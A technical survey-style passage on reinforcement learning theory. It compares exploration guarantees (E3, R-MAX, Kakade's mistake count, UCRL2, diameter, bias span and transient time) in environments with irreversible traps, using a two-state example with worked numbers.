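Brafman and Tennenholtz anticipate the objection that measuring a policy from its worst state makes the task too easy. They ask why the learner should not aim for the value of the best state, or at least of its starting state, and answer that the worst-state value is "the only reasonable choice".

Their argument starts from a learner in a state where one action is best and any other leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, the learner can't tell which action is best until it has tried them all and compared the results. If one action takes it somewhere it can't return from, it can't try the rest. It can therefore learn to behave well only in states that it can visit many times.

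Two copies of the p = 0 example make this precise. In one, action 1 stays in G and action 2 leads to B. In the other, the labels are swapped. The learner starts in G and doesn't know which copy it is in, so, as in Hutter's "heaven" and "hell" example, any learner has a probability of at least 1/2 of making the wrong first choice in one of the copies. Here, though, the learner already has the best payoff and can lose it only by acting wrongly.

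The result gets worse with more actions. If there are k actions and k copies, and in each copy a different action is safe while all the others lead to B, then for every learner there is a copy in which it enters the trap on its first step with probability at least 1 − 1/k. For ten actions, this bound is 90%.

A guarantee must hold in every copy with probability at least 1 − δ, so for δ below 1/2 no learner can guarantee a long-run average above 0 in both of the original copies. Brafman and Tennenholtz are therefore right that the value of the starting state, which is 1 in both, is an unattainable benchmark.

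But the test shows only what a learner can guarantee, and it doesn't take the size of the loss into account. The proof would be the same if B gave a reward of 0.99 instead of 0, although a trapped learner would then lose only 1% of its reward instead of all of it.

The test also does not show that the worst-state value is the only reasonable choice. A learner that chooses its first action by a coin toss, and repeats that action if it is still in G, has an expected long-run average of 1/2 in both copies, so a guarantee about expected return could be higher than 0 here. The argument also gives no reason to count a state such as D, which the learner cannot reach. The lemma behind R-MAX supports a different benchmark, the best T-step return from the agent's current state. Kakade later used this benchmark in an analysis of a modified R-MAX.

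### What the ergodicity assumption covers

Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorem also covers environments with traps, but they advise readers to think mainly of environments without them. They consider their results interesting primarily for irreducible games, in which every state is reachable from every other under any fixed pair of policies that choose one action in each state. For a decision process, they write, this is "precisely the ergodicity property used by Kearns and Singh".

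The journal version of the E3 paper does not support that description, because Kearns and Singh assume there only that every policy is ergodic in their own weaker sense, the unichain condition. Brafman and Tennenholtz cite the 1998 conference version, but the two 2002 papers use "ergodic" for different conditions.

The difference affects which cases the advice covers. When p is above 0, the two-state example is unichain but not irreducible, yet R-MAX's guarantee is still informative. For p = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the benchmark is 1, and the agent has to learn that "try" is a mistake. In an irreducible process, no policy can avoid any state forever, which removes part of the exploration problem.

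Brafman and Tennenholtz favour irreducible games because Hoffman and Karp had shown in 1966 that the best long-run average in such a game does not depend on the start state. The worst-state value then equals the value of the starting state, so the objection to the benchmark no longer applies. For a decision process, the unichain condition is enough to ensure this. Their advice is therefore stricter than necessary for an agent without an opponent, but they are right that independence from the start state makes the guarantee worth having.

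Brafman and Tennenholtz go further in their later paper on coordination and assume ergodicity. The paper concerns several agents who all receive the same payoff and must learn to act together. R-MAX suits this task because it is deterministic. Agents that run identical copies, see the same states and payoffs, and list their joint actions in the same order always compute the same plan, and each can carry out its own part. Brafman and Tennenholtz again define an ergodic process as one in which every policy can reach every state from every other. Under this assumption, a policy has the same value from every start state, so their definition of its value no longer takes the minimum over start states.

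Brafman and Tennenholtz justify the restriction by saying that in other processes an agent's initial choices can have "irreversible consequences", and that nobody can expect an agent without knowledge of the game to choose correctly. They see "little point in theoretical discussions" of learning in such processes. The swapped-labels test supports their premise about uninformed agents but not this conclusion, because the test applies only to a learner that has no information beyond its own trials and must be guaranteed to do well in every copy.

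Later work has dropped one or the other of these conditions. Moldovan and Abbeel's method explores without assuming ergodicity. It restricts the agent to a set of policies guaranteed to be safe and chooses the one that explores best. The agent may explore less than an unrestricted one could, which Moldovan and Abbeel accept in exchange for safety. In experiments, including a simulated exploration of Martian terrain, their method still explored better than the classical methods.

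*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in sufficiently difficult environments, any agent guaranteed to become optimal in the limit ends up destroyed or incapacitated by its exploration. The paper uses this result to question how widely results based on ergodicity apply. It proposes giving the agent a weaker guarantee and having another agent oversee its exploration. The paper compares this to parents keeping a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck, until the child knows enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

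## Kakade's count of mistaken steps without a mixing time

The lemmas behind E3 and R-MAX compare the agent's return with the best T-step return from its current state. The theorems use the mixing time only to turn that comparison into a claim about long-run average payoff. In Chapter 8 of his 2003 thesis, Kakade omits that step. He writes that notions of mixing "seem irrelevant" to how E3 behaves, and he lets the user choose T as a planning horizon. His theorem holds for any T and any finite decision process, including one with traps.

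Kakade's argument starts from E3's two guarantees, one for average payoff and one for discounted return. He points out that each could take the other's form. The average-payoff version could halt with a near-optimal T-step policy, and the discounted version could compete with policies that mix within about 1/(1 − γ) steps. He therefore regards the difference between them as somewhat artificial.

### What counts as a mistake

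Kakade asks how long an agent must explore before it acts near-optimally, and says the question is ill posed until "near-optimally" is defined. An agent with a prior probability for each possible environment would do best to maximise expected total payoff over the whole run. Exploration would then be part of the optimal plan and wouldn't count as a loss. But computing such a plan is usually intractable, and an agent without a prior can't be expected to find the best plan for n steps from only n observations. Kakade instead sets a horizon T shorter than the run and asks whether the agent, from each state it visits, does nearly as well as any agent could over that horizon.

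To make this precise, he divides the run into cycles of T steps. Suppose that at step t the agent is in state i and the cycle has s steps left, including the current one. With payoffs between 0 and 1, let

V_A(t) = E[r_t + … + r_{t+s−1} | history so far] / T

be the return that the algorithm A can expect up to the end of the cycle, and let V*(i, s) be the highest value of this quantity that any algorithm could achieve from state i. Step t is a mistake if

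V_A(t) < V*(i, s) − ε

The sample complexity of exploration is the number of mistakes in the whole run.

V_A(t) is the return of the learning algorithm, including any experiments it will make later in the cycle, so a step can be a mistake even if the current action is harmless. The sum is always divided by T, however few steps remain, so none of the last εT steps of a cycle can count as a mistake. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, these are the last 100 steps.

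Kakade also defines a discounted version, which has no cycles. In this version, a step is a mistake if the algorithm's expected discounted return from that step on is more than ε below the optimum from the current state.

### The upper bound

Kakade proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a modified R-MAX makes at most on the order of

N²·k·T³ / ε³

mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The length of the run does not appear in this bound. An agent that runs for a trillion steps has the same limit on its mistakes as one that runs for a billion.

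The modified algorithm uses E3's balanced wandering in unknown states and plans with R-MAX's optimistic model in known ones. It computes a new policy only when another state becomes known, which happens at most N times, and otherwise looks up its next action in a table.

Using one policy for both exploring and exploiting makes mistakes easier to count. An E3 agent switches between two policies, so its expected return is not the return of either one. Kakade conjectures that a direct adaptation of E3 would have a larger bound in T and 1/ε. The bound would still be polynomial, according to a proof sketch in Langford's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, for a version of E3 that plans to the end of each cycle.

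The proof of the upper bound has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent's model is accurate enough that its best policy is within ε of the best policy in the same optimistic model with exact probabilities. Then, at any step in a known state, either the algorithm's return is within 2ε of the optimum or the agent has a probability above ε of reaching an unknown state before the cycle ends.
2. If a state becomes known after m trials of each action, the agent can reach unknown states at most mNk times before every state is known. Each attempt succeeds with probability above ε, so on the order of mNk/ε attempts are enough, with high probability.
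3. Each attempt lasts at most T steps, which gives a total of about mNkT/ε mistakes.

Step 1 has to hold for every number of remaining steps, because the definition applies to the agent at every step. Brafman and Tennenholtz's lemma covered only complete runs of T steps.

The accuracy condition in step 1 is also weaker than the one in E3's proof. It applies only to the policy that the agent derives from the model, so the estimated probabilities could be poor as long as that policy is good. To find a sufficient m, however, Kakade requires accurate probabilities. He shows that it is enough for the errors in the next-state probabilities to sum to at most about ε/T for each state and action.

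A rough calculation shows how many trials this takes. After m trials, the error in estimating a probability q is about √(q/m). Added over N next states whose probabilities sum to 1, these errors come to at most √(N/m). Setting this equal to ε/T gives

m = N·T² / ε²

Requiring each of the N estimates to be within ε/(NT) would instead take N²T²/ε² trials. Kakade saves a factor of N by allowing larger errors for more probable transitions.

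In the two-state example with p = 0.01, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, dropping constants and logarithms makes m about 2 × 10⁸. E3's formula gave 1.6 × 10¹⁷, and R-MAX's gave about 5 × 10¹⁴. The bound on mistakes is 8 × 10¹².

### The lower bound

Kakade also proves that, for every algorithm, some environment forces it to make on the order of N·k·T/ε mistakes. For the numbers above, this lower bound is 40,000. The upper bound is larger by a factor of m, the number of trials the agent uses to build its model. Kakade took this gap as a sign that an agent might not need an accurate model to act well.

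The environment in Kakade's proof has one state with reward 1, and all the others have reward 0. In each zero-reward state, one action leads to the rewarding state with a probability of order ε/T, and the other k − 1 do nothing. The agent has to try an action about T/ε times before it can expect to see whether it works. It has k actions to test in each of nearly N states, and until it finds the right one, its return is more than ε below the optimum.

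The mistakes add up only if the agent visits all of these states. If the rewarding state had no exit, an agent that found a way in from one state would never need to learn about the others. Kakade therefore gives the rewarding state a small probability of sending the agent to a random other state, so over a long enough run the agent has to solve every state. The agent would make far fewer mistakes in an environment that never returned it to its unsolved states.

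In deterministic environments, the upper and lower bounds agree at order NkT. One trial of an action reveals its effect, so m = 1, and every attempt to reach an unknown state succeeds. Langford illustrates the lower bound with a "key lock", a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and all others send it back to the beginning. Only the last state has a reward.

### From few mistakes to a high average

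The chronology *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Kakade with removing the mixing-time assumption. Counting mistakes does not require the assumption, but a guarantee about average payoff still requires something like it. Kakade says that E3's result follows from his with "appropriate additional ergodicity assumptions", but does not write out the derivation.

It goes as follows. Let b be a benchmark that the agent can nearly reach within one cycle, wherever the cycle begins:

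U*(i, T) ≥ b − ε for every state i in which a cycle begins

At the start of a cycle, s = T and V*(i, s) is the same as U*(i, T). If the first step is not a mistake, the expected average payoff over the cycle is therefore at least b − 2ε. Suppose that F cycles do begin with a mistake. Each could cost the agent all its payoff for T steps, so over n steps the average is at least

b − 2ε − F·T/n

apart from chance variation, which becomes negligible over many cycles. Kakade's proof limits F to the order of mNk/ε, or N²kT²/ε³. The last term is then at most ε once n reaches the order of

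N²·k·T³ / ε⁴

For the example with p = 0.01, this is about 8 × 10¹³ steps, compared with 3.2 × 10²² for the original E3.

Recovery is now a separate premise, because the limit on F holds in every finite decision process, while the condition on U* depends on the environment and the chosen T. If the best policy mixes within T steps, the condition holds with b = opt, by the same inequality that Kearns and Singh needed. The condition is weaker than a mixing-time assumption because it applies only to states where a cycle begins and only to the horizon T, and because different policies can achieve the required return from different states.

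If T is too short for this premise to hold, an agent can make no mistakes and still collect very little reward. In G, "stay" and "try" both give a reward of 1 on the current step, so they are equally good on the last step of a cycle. An agent that knows both states and breaks the tie in favour of "try" stays in G until the last step and then moves to B. It starts the next cycle in B, returns to G when it can, and repeats this. Its return is optimal at every step by Kakade's definition, so its count is 0.

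With p = 0.01 and T = 1,000, this agent still averages 0.90, because it spends most of each cycle in G. With T = 100, it averages only about 0.37, although "stay" would earn 1. The modified R-MAX could behave exactly this way even after learning everything about the environment. Kakade acknowledges that mixing gives some reassurance that planning over a shorter horizon is sensible. In this example, a user who knows the mixing time of "stay" can tell how large T must be to limit the loss.

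### The count when p = 0

Now let p = 0 and T = 1,000, with the agent starting in G. Like E3, the modified R-MAX takes "try" by its second action. If it takes "try" first, V_A is 0.001 and V* is 1, so the step is a mistake. If it takes "stay" first, the first two steps are mistakes, because V_A is 0.002 and then 0.001, while V* is 1 and then 0.999.

Every later step is optimal, because the agent is in B, where the best possible return is 0, and it gets 0. It therefore makes at most two mistakes in a run of any length.

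| | p = 0.01 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent takes "try" while learning | 2 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Steps that count as mistakes | more than 10¹⁰ | at most 2 |
| Average payoff in the long run | at least 0.90 | 0 |

For p = 0.01, the agent gets back to G after about 100 steps and continues testing until it has tried each action m times. Most of the steps it spends waiting in B also count as mistakes. Its action there makes no difference, but its expected return is low because it will choose "try" again soon after it gets back. This phase would last longer if getting back to G took longer, but it ends after one visit if the agent can never get back.

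Kakade warns that his guarantee means the agent acts near-optimally only from the states "it happens to visit", not that it finds a near-optimal policy from every state. When p = 0, the agent has tried each action in G at most once, even after a million steps in B. If an engineer moved it back to G, it would have to resume its experiments there, and its next "try" would put it in the trap again.

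Guarantees that cover every state require a way to reach those states. For example, *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) requires the learner to stop and return a policy whose long-run average reward is within ε of the optimum from any initial state, and it assumes that the environment is communicating. In *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) proved the first finite-sample guarantees for learning from a single run in average-reward processes that are weakly communicating, a condition that also excludes the trap.

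### Later work with the same criterion

Kakade's count became a standard way to measure learning under discounted return. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it makes fewer mistakes than some polynomial in N, k, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). They compare this with Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model, in which a learner makes a series of predictions and may get only a limited number wrong. The mistakes can come at any time, as in that model, and the definition doesn't limit how bad each one is.

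Strehl and colleagues argue that this criterion is more practical because its bounds do not contain a mixing time or a diameter. Those may be hard to determine in advance, whereas the user already knows γ. They prove such bounds for R-MAX and for Delayed Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without building a model of the transitions.

Their bound for Delayed Q-learning grows linearly with N, while their bound for R-MAX grows as N². Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, showed that a model-based algorithm can avoid the N² growth. MorMax, their variant of R-MAX, uses much smaller batches of samples, but collects new batches for states it already knows and updates its estimates when their values have fallen enough. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, then obtained upper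 and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, assuming each action leads to at most two possible next states. They used Bernstein's inequality, which requires fewer samples when an outcome varies little, as with escape from B when p is small.

The table compares these bounds with Kakade's by setting T = 1/(1 − γ) and replacing an error of ε in the discounted total with an error of ε per step. It ignores constants and logarithms. The numbers are for N = 2, k = 2, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

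| Algorithm | Upper bound on mistakes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | N²kT³/ε³ | 8 × 10¹² |
| Delayed Q-learning | NkT⁴/ε⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| MorMax | NkT⁴/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lattimore and Hutter's UCRL variant | NkT/ε² | 4 × 10⁵ |

The improvement from 8 × 10¹² to 4 × 10⁵ supports Kakade's suspicion that the factor of m was too large. Without the assumption about next states, Lattimore and Hutter's upper bound has another factor of N. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes online learning in discounted processes as not fully settled.

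Szita and Szepesvári also found a gap in earlier proofs. Earlier versions of a lemma about estimates from m samples, including one in the next chapter of Kakade's thesis, did not allow for the agent never collecting all m. An agent may stop visiting a state because it no longer looks worthwhile or, as with G at p = 0, because it cannot get back. Szita and Szepesvári fill in the missing samples with the true probabilities. This is valid because the agent never uses the filled-in estimates, which exist only in the analysis.

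The criterion applies even when states never recur. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments whose behaviour may depend on the entire history, so the agent never faces the same situation twice. The agent knows only that the true environment is one of M candidates. Their algorithm eliminates a candidate when its predicted rewards differ too much from those received. With high probability, the algorithm makes on the order of M/(ε²(1 − γ)³) mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

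Lattimore and colleagues make no assumption about recovery. They say that in undiscounted learning, by contrast, bounds on regret (the payoff lost compared with following an optimal policy from the start) require some form of ergodicity.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies Kakade's method of proof to tasks where rewards depend on past events. The paper models the environment and the record of past events separately. Whenever the agent's policy is not near-optimal, the agent has a good chance of reaching an unknown part of one of the two models, which can happen only a limited number of times.

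### Loss along the learner's own path

Auer and colleagues object to measuring an agent's loss from the states the agent itself has reached. They direct the objection at a related measure, the average loss, which Strehl and Littman (2005) introduced in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*. The average loss is the mean, over all steps of the run, of the optimal discounted value of the agent's current state minus the discounted payoff the agent receives from then on. Strehl and Littman prove that an algorithm with few mistakes by Kakade's definition also has a low average loss.

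Both measures compare the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the agent's current state. Auer and colleagues want a comparison with an optimal policy that has followed its own path from the beginning. To show how different the results can be, they set γ = 0. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward then has no loss along its own path, even if it never moves to the states where an optimal policy would collect much higher rewards.

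The two-state example with T = 1 is similar. The current payoff depends only on the current state, so no action can be a mistake. An agent that always chooses "try" has a mistake count of 0 for every p, but at p = 0.01 it earns about 0.01 on average when it could have earned 1.

A longer horizon corrects this fault when the agent can recover, but not when p = 0. With γ = 0.99 and an optimal value of 100, an agent that chooses "stay" and then "try" loses about 98 on the first step, 99 on the second, and 0 on every later step. Over a million steps, its average loss is about 0.0002, even though it earns a total reward of 2 instead of the million it would have earned by staying in G.

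A learner without prior knowledge can nevertheless meet Kakade's criterion. In the two copies of the trap with the action labels swapped, no learner can be sure of avoiding B in both. Any guarantee measured along the path of an optimal policy must therefore exclude these environments or allow for a large loss. Auer and colleagues exclude them by assuming a finite diameter, which they say seems necessary for interesting bounds on regret. Kakade's theorem applies to these environments and still requires the agent to make good use of whatever options remain inside the trap.

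The objection is more serious for someone who uses the count to choose between agents. Suppose G has ten safe actions with different payoffs and an eleventh that leads to B, with p = 0. One agent takes the eleventh action first, so it makes a single mistake and earns nothing afterwards. Another agent, given advance knowledge of the trap, tests each safe action 1,000 times and then keeps to the best one. It may make up to 10,000 mistakes, but it earns far more.

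## Diameter and other later measures of recovery

Kakade's count leaves out whatever a learner loses by moving to a worse state. Auer and colleagues include that loss by comparing the learner with an optimal policy that has been running since the first step. Suppose the best long-run average, U*, is the same from every state. The learner's regret after n steps is then

regret(n) = n·U* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)

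If the regret grows more slowly than n, the learner's average payoff approaches U*. In the two-state example with p = 0.01, U* is 1, and each "try" adds about 100 to the regret. The start state also has a small effect, since an agent that begins in B has an expected regret of 100 even if it makes no mistakes.

### The diameter and UCRL2

To limit the cost of a mistake, Auer and colleagues use the diameter D, the largest expected travel time between two states under the best policy for each trip:

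D = max over i ≠ j of [ min over π of E(steps from i to j under π) ]

In the two-state example, the longest trip is from B to G, so D = 1/p, which is 100 for p = 0.01.

Auer and colleagues require a finite diameter D because a learner that explores may end up in a bad part of the environment and then need up to D steps to get back to a good part. They compare this with a multi-armed bandit, which has only one state. There, a bad action loses the agent at most one payoff, because it can choose again on the next step.

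The comparison also suggests how regret should depend on D. The best possible regret for a bandit with K actions is of order √(K·n). A decision process has N·k state-action pairs to test. If every test takes D steps, the agent has time for only n/D tests and can lose up to D on each, which gives regret of order D·√(N·k·n/D) = √(D·N·k·n).

Auer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than this in the worst case. If N and k are at least 10, D is not too small and n is at least D·N·k, then for every algorithm there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least

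0.015 · √(D·N·k·n)

Their own algorithm, UCRL2, comes fairly close. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret from any start state is at most

34 · D·N · √(k·n·log(n/δ))

UCRL2 keeps a range of plausible payoffs and transition probabilities for every state and action. These ranges define a set of decision processes that, with high probability, contains the true one. The agent looks for the process in the set with the highest achievable long-run average and computes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. It follows this policy until the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles, then narrows the ranges and plans again. Like R-MAX, UCRL2 plans optimistically where data are limited, but its optimism shrinks with every trial instead of ending after a fixed number. In G, "stay" already gives the maximum payoff of 1, so the agent has a reason to choose "try" only while its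 data allow that "try" could be equally good. UCRL2 needs N, k and δ as inputs, but not ε, D or a mixing time.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper bound is larger than the lower one by a factor of √(D·N). *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* lists later improvements, including a 2019 algorithm by Zhang and Ji that matches the order of the lower bound but takes time exponential in the number of states. The lower bound concerns the worst environment of a given size and diameter, and regret may be much lower in an easier one. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a lower bound for each communicating environment, a problem that had been open for decades.

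### How many steps the two-state example needs

A bound on regret can be converted into a number of steps. If the regret is of order D·N·√(k·n), the average loss per step is D·N·√(k/n), which falls to ε when n is about D²N²k/ε². With the constants and the logarithm, Auer and colleagues' Corollary 3 requires

n ≥ 4 · 34² · (D²N²k/ε²) · log(34·D·N·k/(δε))

For D = 100, N = k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10¹¹ steps. The table compares the guarantees, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. T is again the mixing time of "stay", 1/(pε).

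| Guarantee | Order of the number of steps | Value for p = 0.01, ε = 0.1 | Growth in p and ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | N⁵T⁵/ε⁶ | 3.2 × 10²² | 1/(p⁵ε¹¹) |
| Derived from Kakade's count | N²kT³/ε⁴ | 8 × 10¹³ | 1/(p³ε⁷) |
| UCRL2 | N²kD²/ε² | 8 × 10⁶ | 1/(p²ε²) |

The powers of ε also determine how regret grows over time. If an algorithm needs C/ε³ steps to bring its average loss down to ε, the smallest ε it can guarantee over n steps is (C/n)^(1/3), so its total loss, ε·n, is of order n^(2/3). Auer and colleagues use this argument to criticise E3 and R-MAX. They say the guarantees for these algorithms give regret of order n^(2/3) at best, compared with √n for UCRL2. After 10¹² steps, √n is a million and n^(2/3) is a hundred million.

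This estimate makes E3 look better than its 1998 bound justifies, because that bound grows as 1/ε⁶ even when T is fixed. With the growth rates in the table, which account for the growth of T, the same calculation gives regret of order n^(10/11) for E3 and n^(6/7) for the guarantee derived from Kakade's count. An E3 agent also has to choose ε in advance, for a run of known length. If it keeps ε fixed, the theorem allows it to lose ε on every step forever.

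### Comparison with the ε-return mixing time

The diameter D depends only on the transitions, whereas the ε-return mixing time T also depends on the payoffs, the policy and ε. The optimal policy's mixing time can be about D/ε. In the two-state example with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, D is 100 and T is 1,000.

Zurek and Chen, in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, credit Bartlett and Tewari with showing that the optimal policy's bias span is at most D when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A policy's mixing time is at most its span divided by ε, so a communicating environment always has an optimal policy that mixes within D/ε steps, rounded up. The two-state example reaches this limit.

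The diameter can also be much larger than the mixing time. In the earlier example of two equally good rooms, D is 10,000 but the mixing time is 1. The diameter includes the time it takes to cross between the rooms, even though the slow crossing doesn't reduce the agent's return.

The two measures differ most when recovery becomes impossible. The table uses ε = δ = 0.1.

| p | Diameter | Mixing time of "stay" | Steps required by Corollary 3 |
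|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6 × 10¹³ |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | no guarantee |

At p = 0, no policy leads from B to G, so the diameter is infinite and the theorem does not apply. One can therefore tell from the diameter that recovery is impossible, whereas with the mixing time one can tell only from the lower benchmark.

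In a short run, the diameter-based regret bound is also no more useful when recovery is very slow than when it is impossible. Regret cannot exceed n in this example, so the bound is informative only when it is below n. With δ = 0.1, it falls below n after about 2 × 10⁹ steps for p = 0.01 and about 3 × 10¹³ steps for p = 0.0001. A learner with only a billion steps gets no useful guarantee at either value of p, just as it gets none at p = 0.

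Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, object to comparing a short run with a long-run average. They give the example of a learner that starts in a region with payoffs between 0 and 1, separated from a region with payoffs between 2 and 3 by a chain of states that each cost 1. If the run is no longer than the chain, the learner should stay where it is, but the usual regret counts staying as a loss. Liu and Su argue that the usual comparison is reasonable because of assumptions that the diameter, bias span or mixing time is short. They propose a discounted regret measured along the learner's own path, and bound it without such assumptions. Like Kakade's count, their measure leaves out the loss from entering a trap. At p = 0, an agent that chooses "try" on its first step has a discounted regret of 0.

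Some later regret bounds do use a mixing time. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, Ortner (2019) proves a regret bound of order √(t·N·k·n), ignoring logarithms, where t is the longest ordinary mixing time of any policy. He fixes the accuracy at 1/4, so t does not grow as ε shrinks. In the two-state example with p = 0.01, t is 138, close to the diameter of 100.

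The theorem, though, applies only after a large number of steps, which depends on the smallest share of time any policy spends in a state it keeps visiting. Under "try", the agent spends only about 1% of its time in G, so the theorem requires about 8 × 10²¹ steps for δ = 0.1. The algorithm also has to evaluate each of the k^N policies separately.

### Bias span

A long return trip matters only if the agent loses payoff on the way. Bartlett and Tewari therefore replace the diameter in the regret bound with an upper bound on the bias span of an optimal policy. The bias span is the most total payoff the agent can lose by starting in one state instead of another. In the example of the two equally good rooms, the span is 0 although the diameter is 10,000.

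In the two-state example, the span and the diameter are both 1/p. If p = 0.01 and the reward in B were 0.99, the diameter would still be 100 but the span would be 1. The agent would take just as long to undo a mistake, but would lose a hundredth as much reward.

The bias span is also finite in every finite decision process, including those with states that the agent can never revisit. In a weakly communicating process, some states may be transient under every policy. The diameter is then infinite, even though the agent can recover from any mistake that affects its long-run return.

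Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, requires an upper bound on the span as input. They also proposed a version that starts from a guess of the bound and doubles it when necessary, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric found a major flaw in the proof for that version (*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, 2018). Boone and Zhang's later algorithm does not need such a bound.

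Like the mixing time, the bias span does not reveal the trap at p = 0. It too compares the payoffs from each state with the long-run return from that same state, so the span of "stay" is 0. REGAL's guarantee does not cover this case because it separately assumes that the process is weakly communicating.

### Transient time and learning with a simulator

Zurek and Chen study environments with no restriction on the transitions, including those with traps, and show that the span alone does not determine how many samples a learner needs. Suppose two actions in a state F each keep the agent there for 1,000 steps on average, then send it permanently either to a state with reward 1 or to one with reward 0. The actions differ slightly in how often they lead to the better state. If the reward in F equals the better action's long-run average reward, the span is 0. But the learner must observe on the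 order of 1/ε² departures from F to tell the actions apart, and each departure takes about 1,000 samples.

Zurek and Chen therefore add a second parameter, the transient time. It is the longest expected time, over all policies and start states, before the agent reaches one of the policy's recurrent classes. If τ is the transient time and H is the bias span of the optimal policy, the learner needs on the order of

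N·k·(τ + H) / ε²

samples, ignoring logarithms, and they prove that this is the best possible order. The result is a policy whose long-run return is within ε of the best attainable from every start state.

For the two-state example with p = 0.01, both τ and H are 100, so the bound is about 80,000 samples for ε = 0.1. With p = 0.0001, the bound is about 8 million. At p = 0, τ is 1, because the only transient state is G under "try", which the agent leaves after one step. H is 0, but Zurek and Chen treat it as at least 1, which gives a bound of about 800 samples.

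The number of samples falls sharply at p = 0, as E3's mixing time did, but here the guarantee remains useful. It requires the learned policy to earn at least 0.9 from G, so the policy has to choose "stay" there. Zurek and Chen can guarantee this because they assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state, which lets the learner sample "try" in G any number of times without getting stuck in B. They note that low regret is "trivially impossible" in such environments for a learner with a single run. Their method also requires knowing in advance how large τ and H are, since it uses them to choose a discount factor.

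### A single run when some states are out of reach

The diameter can be infinite even when there is no trap. Suppose we add a third state to the two-state example, and no action leads to it. The diameter becomes infinite even for p = 0.01, although the agent can still recover from every mistake. Fruit and colleagues point out that unreachable states are common, because designers often cannot tell which states an agent can reach. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall of bricks with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but a player who starts with a solid wall can never produce it.

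UCRL2 assumes that a state it has never visited gives the maximum reward and that some action might lead there, so it may keep searching for an unreachable state and incur regret proportional to n. After n steps, Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, rules out a transition to an unvisited state if the agent has tried the action more than about √(n/(N·k)) times without getting there. With three states and two actions, this threshold is about 400 trials after a million steps. The threshold rises with n, so the agent later reconsiders transitions it had ruled out. TUCRL's regret is of order √n and depends only on the diameter of the part of the environment the agent can reach.

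The algorithm also works in multichain processes, but only if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. An agent that starts in G at p = 0 does not meet this condition. Even without traps, uncertainty about which states are reachable can increase regret. When the process is communicating, UCRL2 can achieve regret that grows only with the logarithm of n. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret in weakly communicating processes without first having regret proportional to n for an exponentially long time.

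More recent work on single runs extends these results to other algorithms but still makes some assumption about recovery. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) proves regret of order √n for a policy-gradient method, which improves a policy by making small changes to its parameters. Earlier regret bounds for such methods assumed ergodicity, while this one assumes only the weaker unichain condition, which allows transient states but still excludes avoidable traps.

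Lee and colleagues cover weakly communicating processes. Their learner follows a fixed policy that gives every action some probability, waits until it has probably left the transient states, and then lists the states it keeps visiting. It uses data from these states to compute a policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best from every state. The number of steps this takes grows as 1/ε². The guarantee does not cover payoffs during learning. In the two-state example with p = 0.01, a learner that picked its actions at random would spend about two steps in G for every 100 in B, and earn only about 0.02 per step until it finished learning. At p = 0, any policy that gives "try" some probability eventually leads to the trap.

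In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) drop the condition on recovery but give the learner the transition graph, which shows the states that each action can lead to but not the probabilities. Their algorithm uses the graph to divide the environment into regions within which the agent can always get back to where it was. In the two-state example with p = 0, the regions are B and G, with "try" excluded from G. The algorithm learns the best average reward in each region and then works out whether the agent should stay in its region or leave for another.

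With probability 1, the estimates converge to the best long-run return from every state, and after some finite time the algorithm produces optimal policies. Yu and Heidt do not bound that time. They note that one run may not provide enough data in a multichain process. An agent in G would know from the graph that "try" is irreversible, but to learn the reward in B it would need data from a second run or from another agent already in B.

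### Learners that do not assume recovery

Some learners avoid irreversible actions by taking only those they can probably undo. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent must be able to return to a home state with at least a set probability, such as 0.95, if someone stops the experiment at a random time. For a helicopter, this means being able to land safely whenever the operator recalls it. Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works across the environments the agent considers possible, which is stricter than the communicating condition. If the way back is to the left in one possible environment and upwards in another, the trip is unsafe because the agent doesn't know which way to go, even though a way back exists in both.

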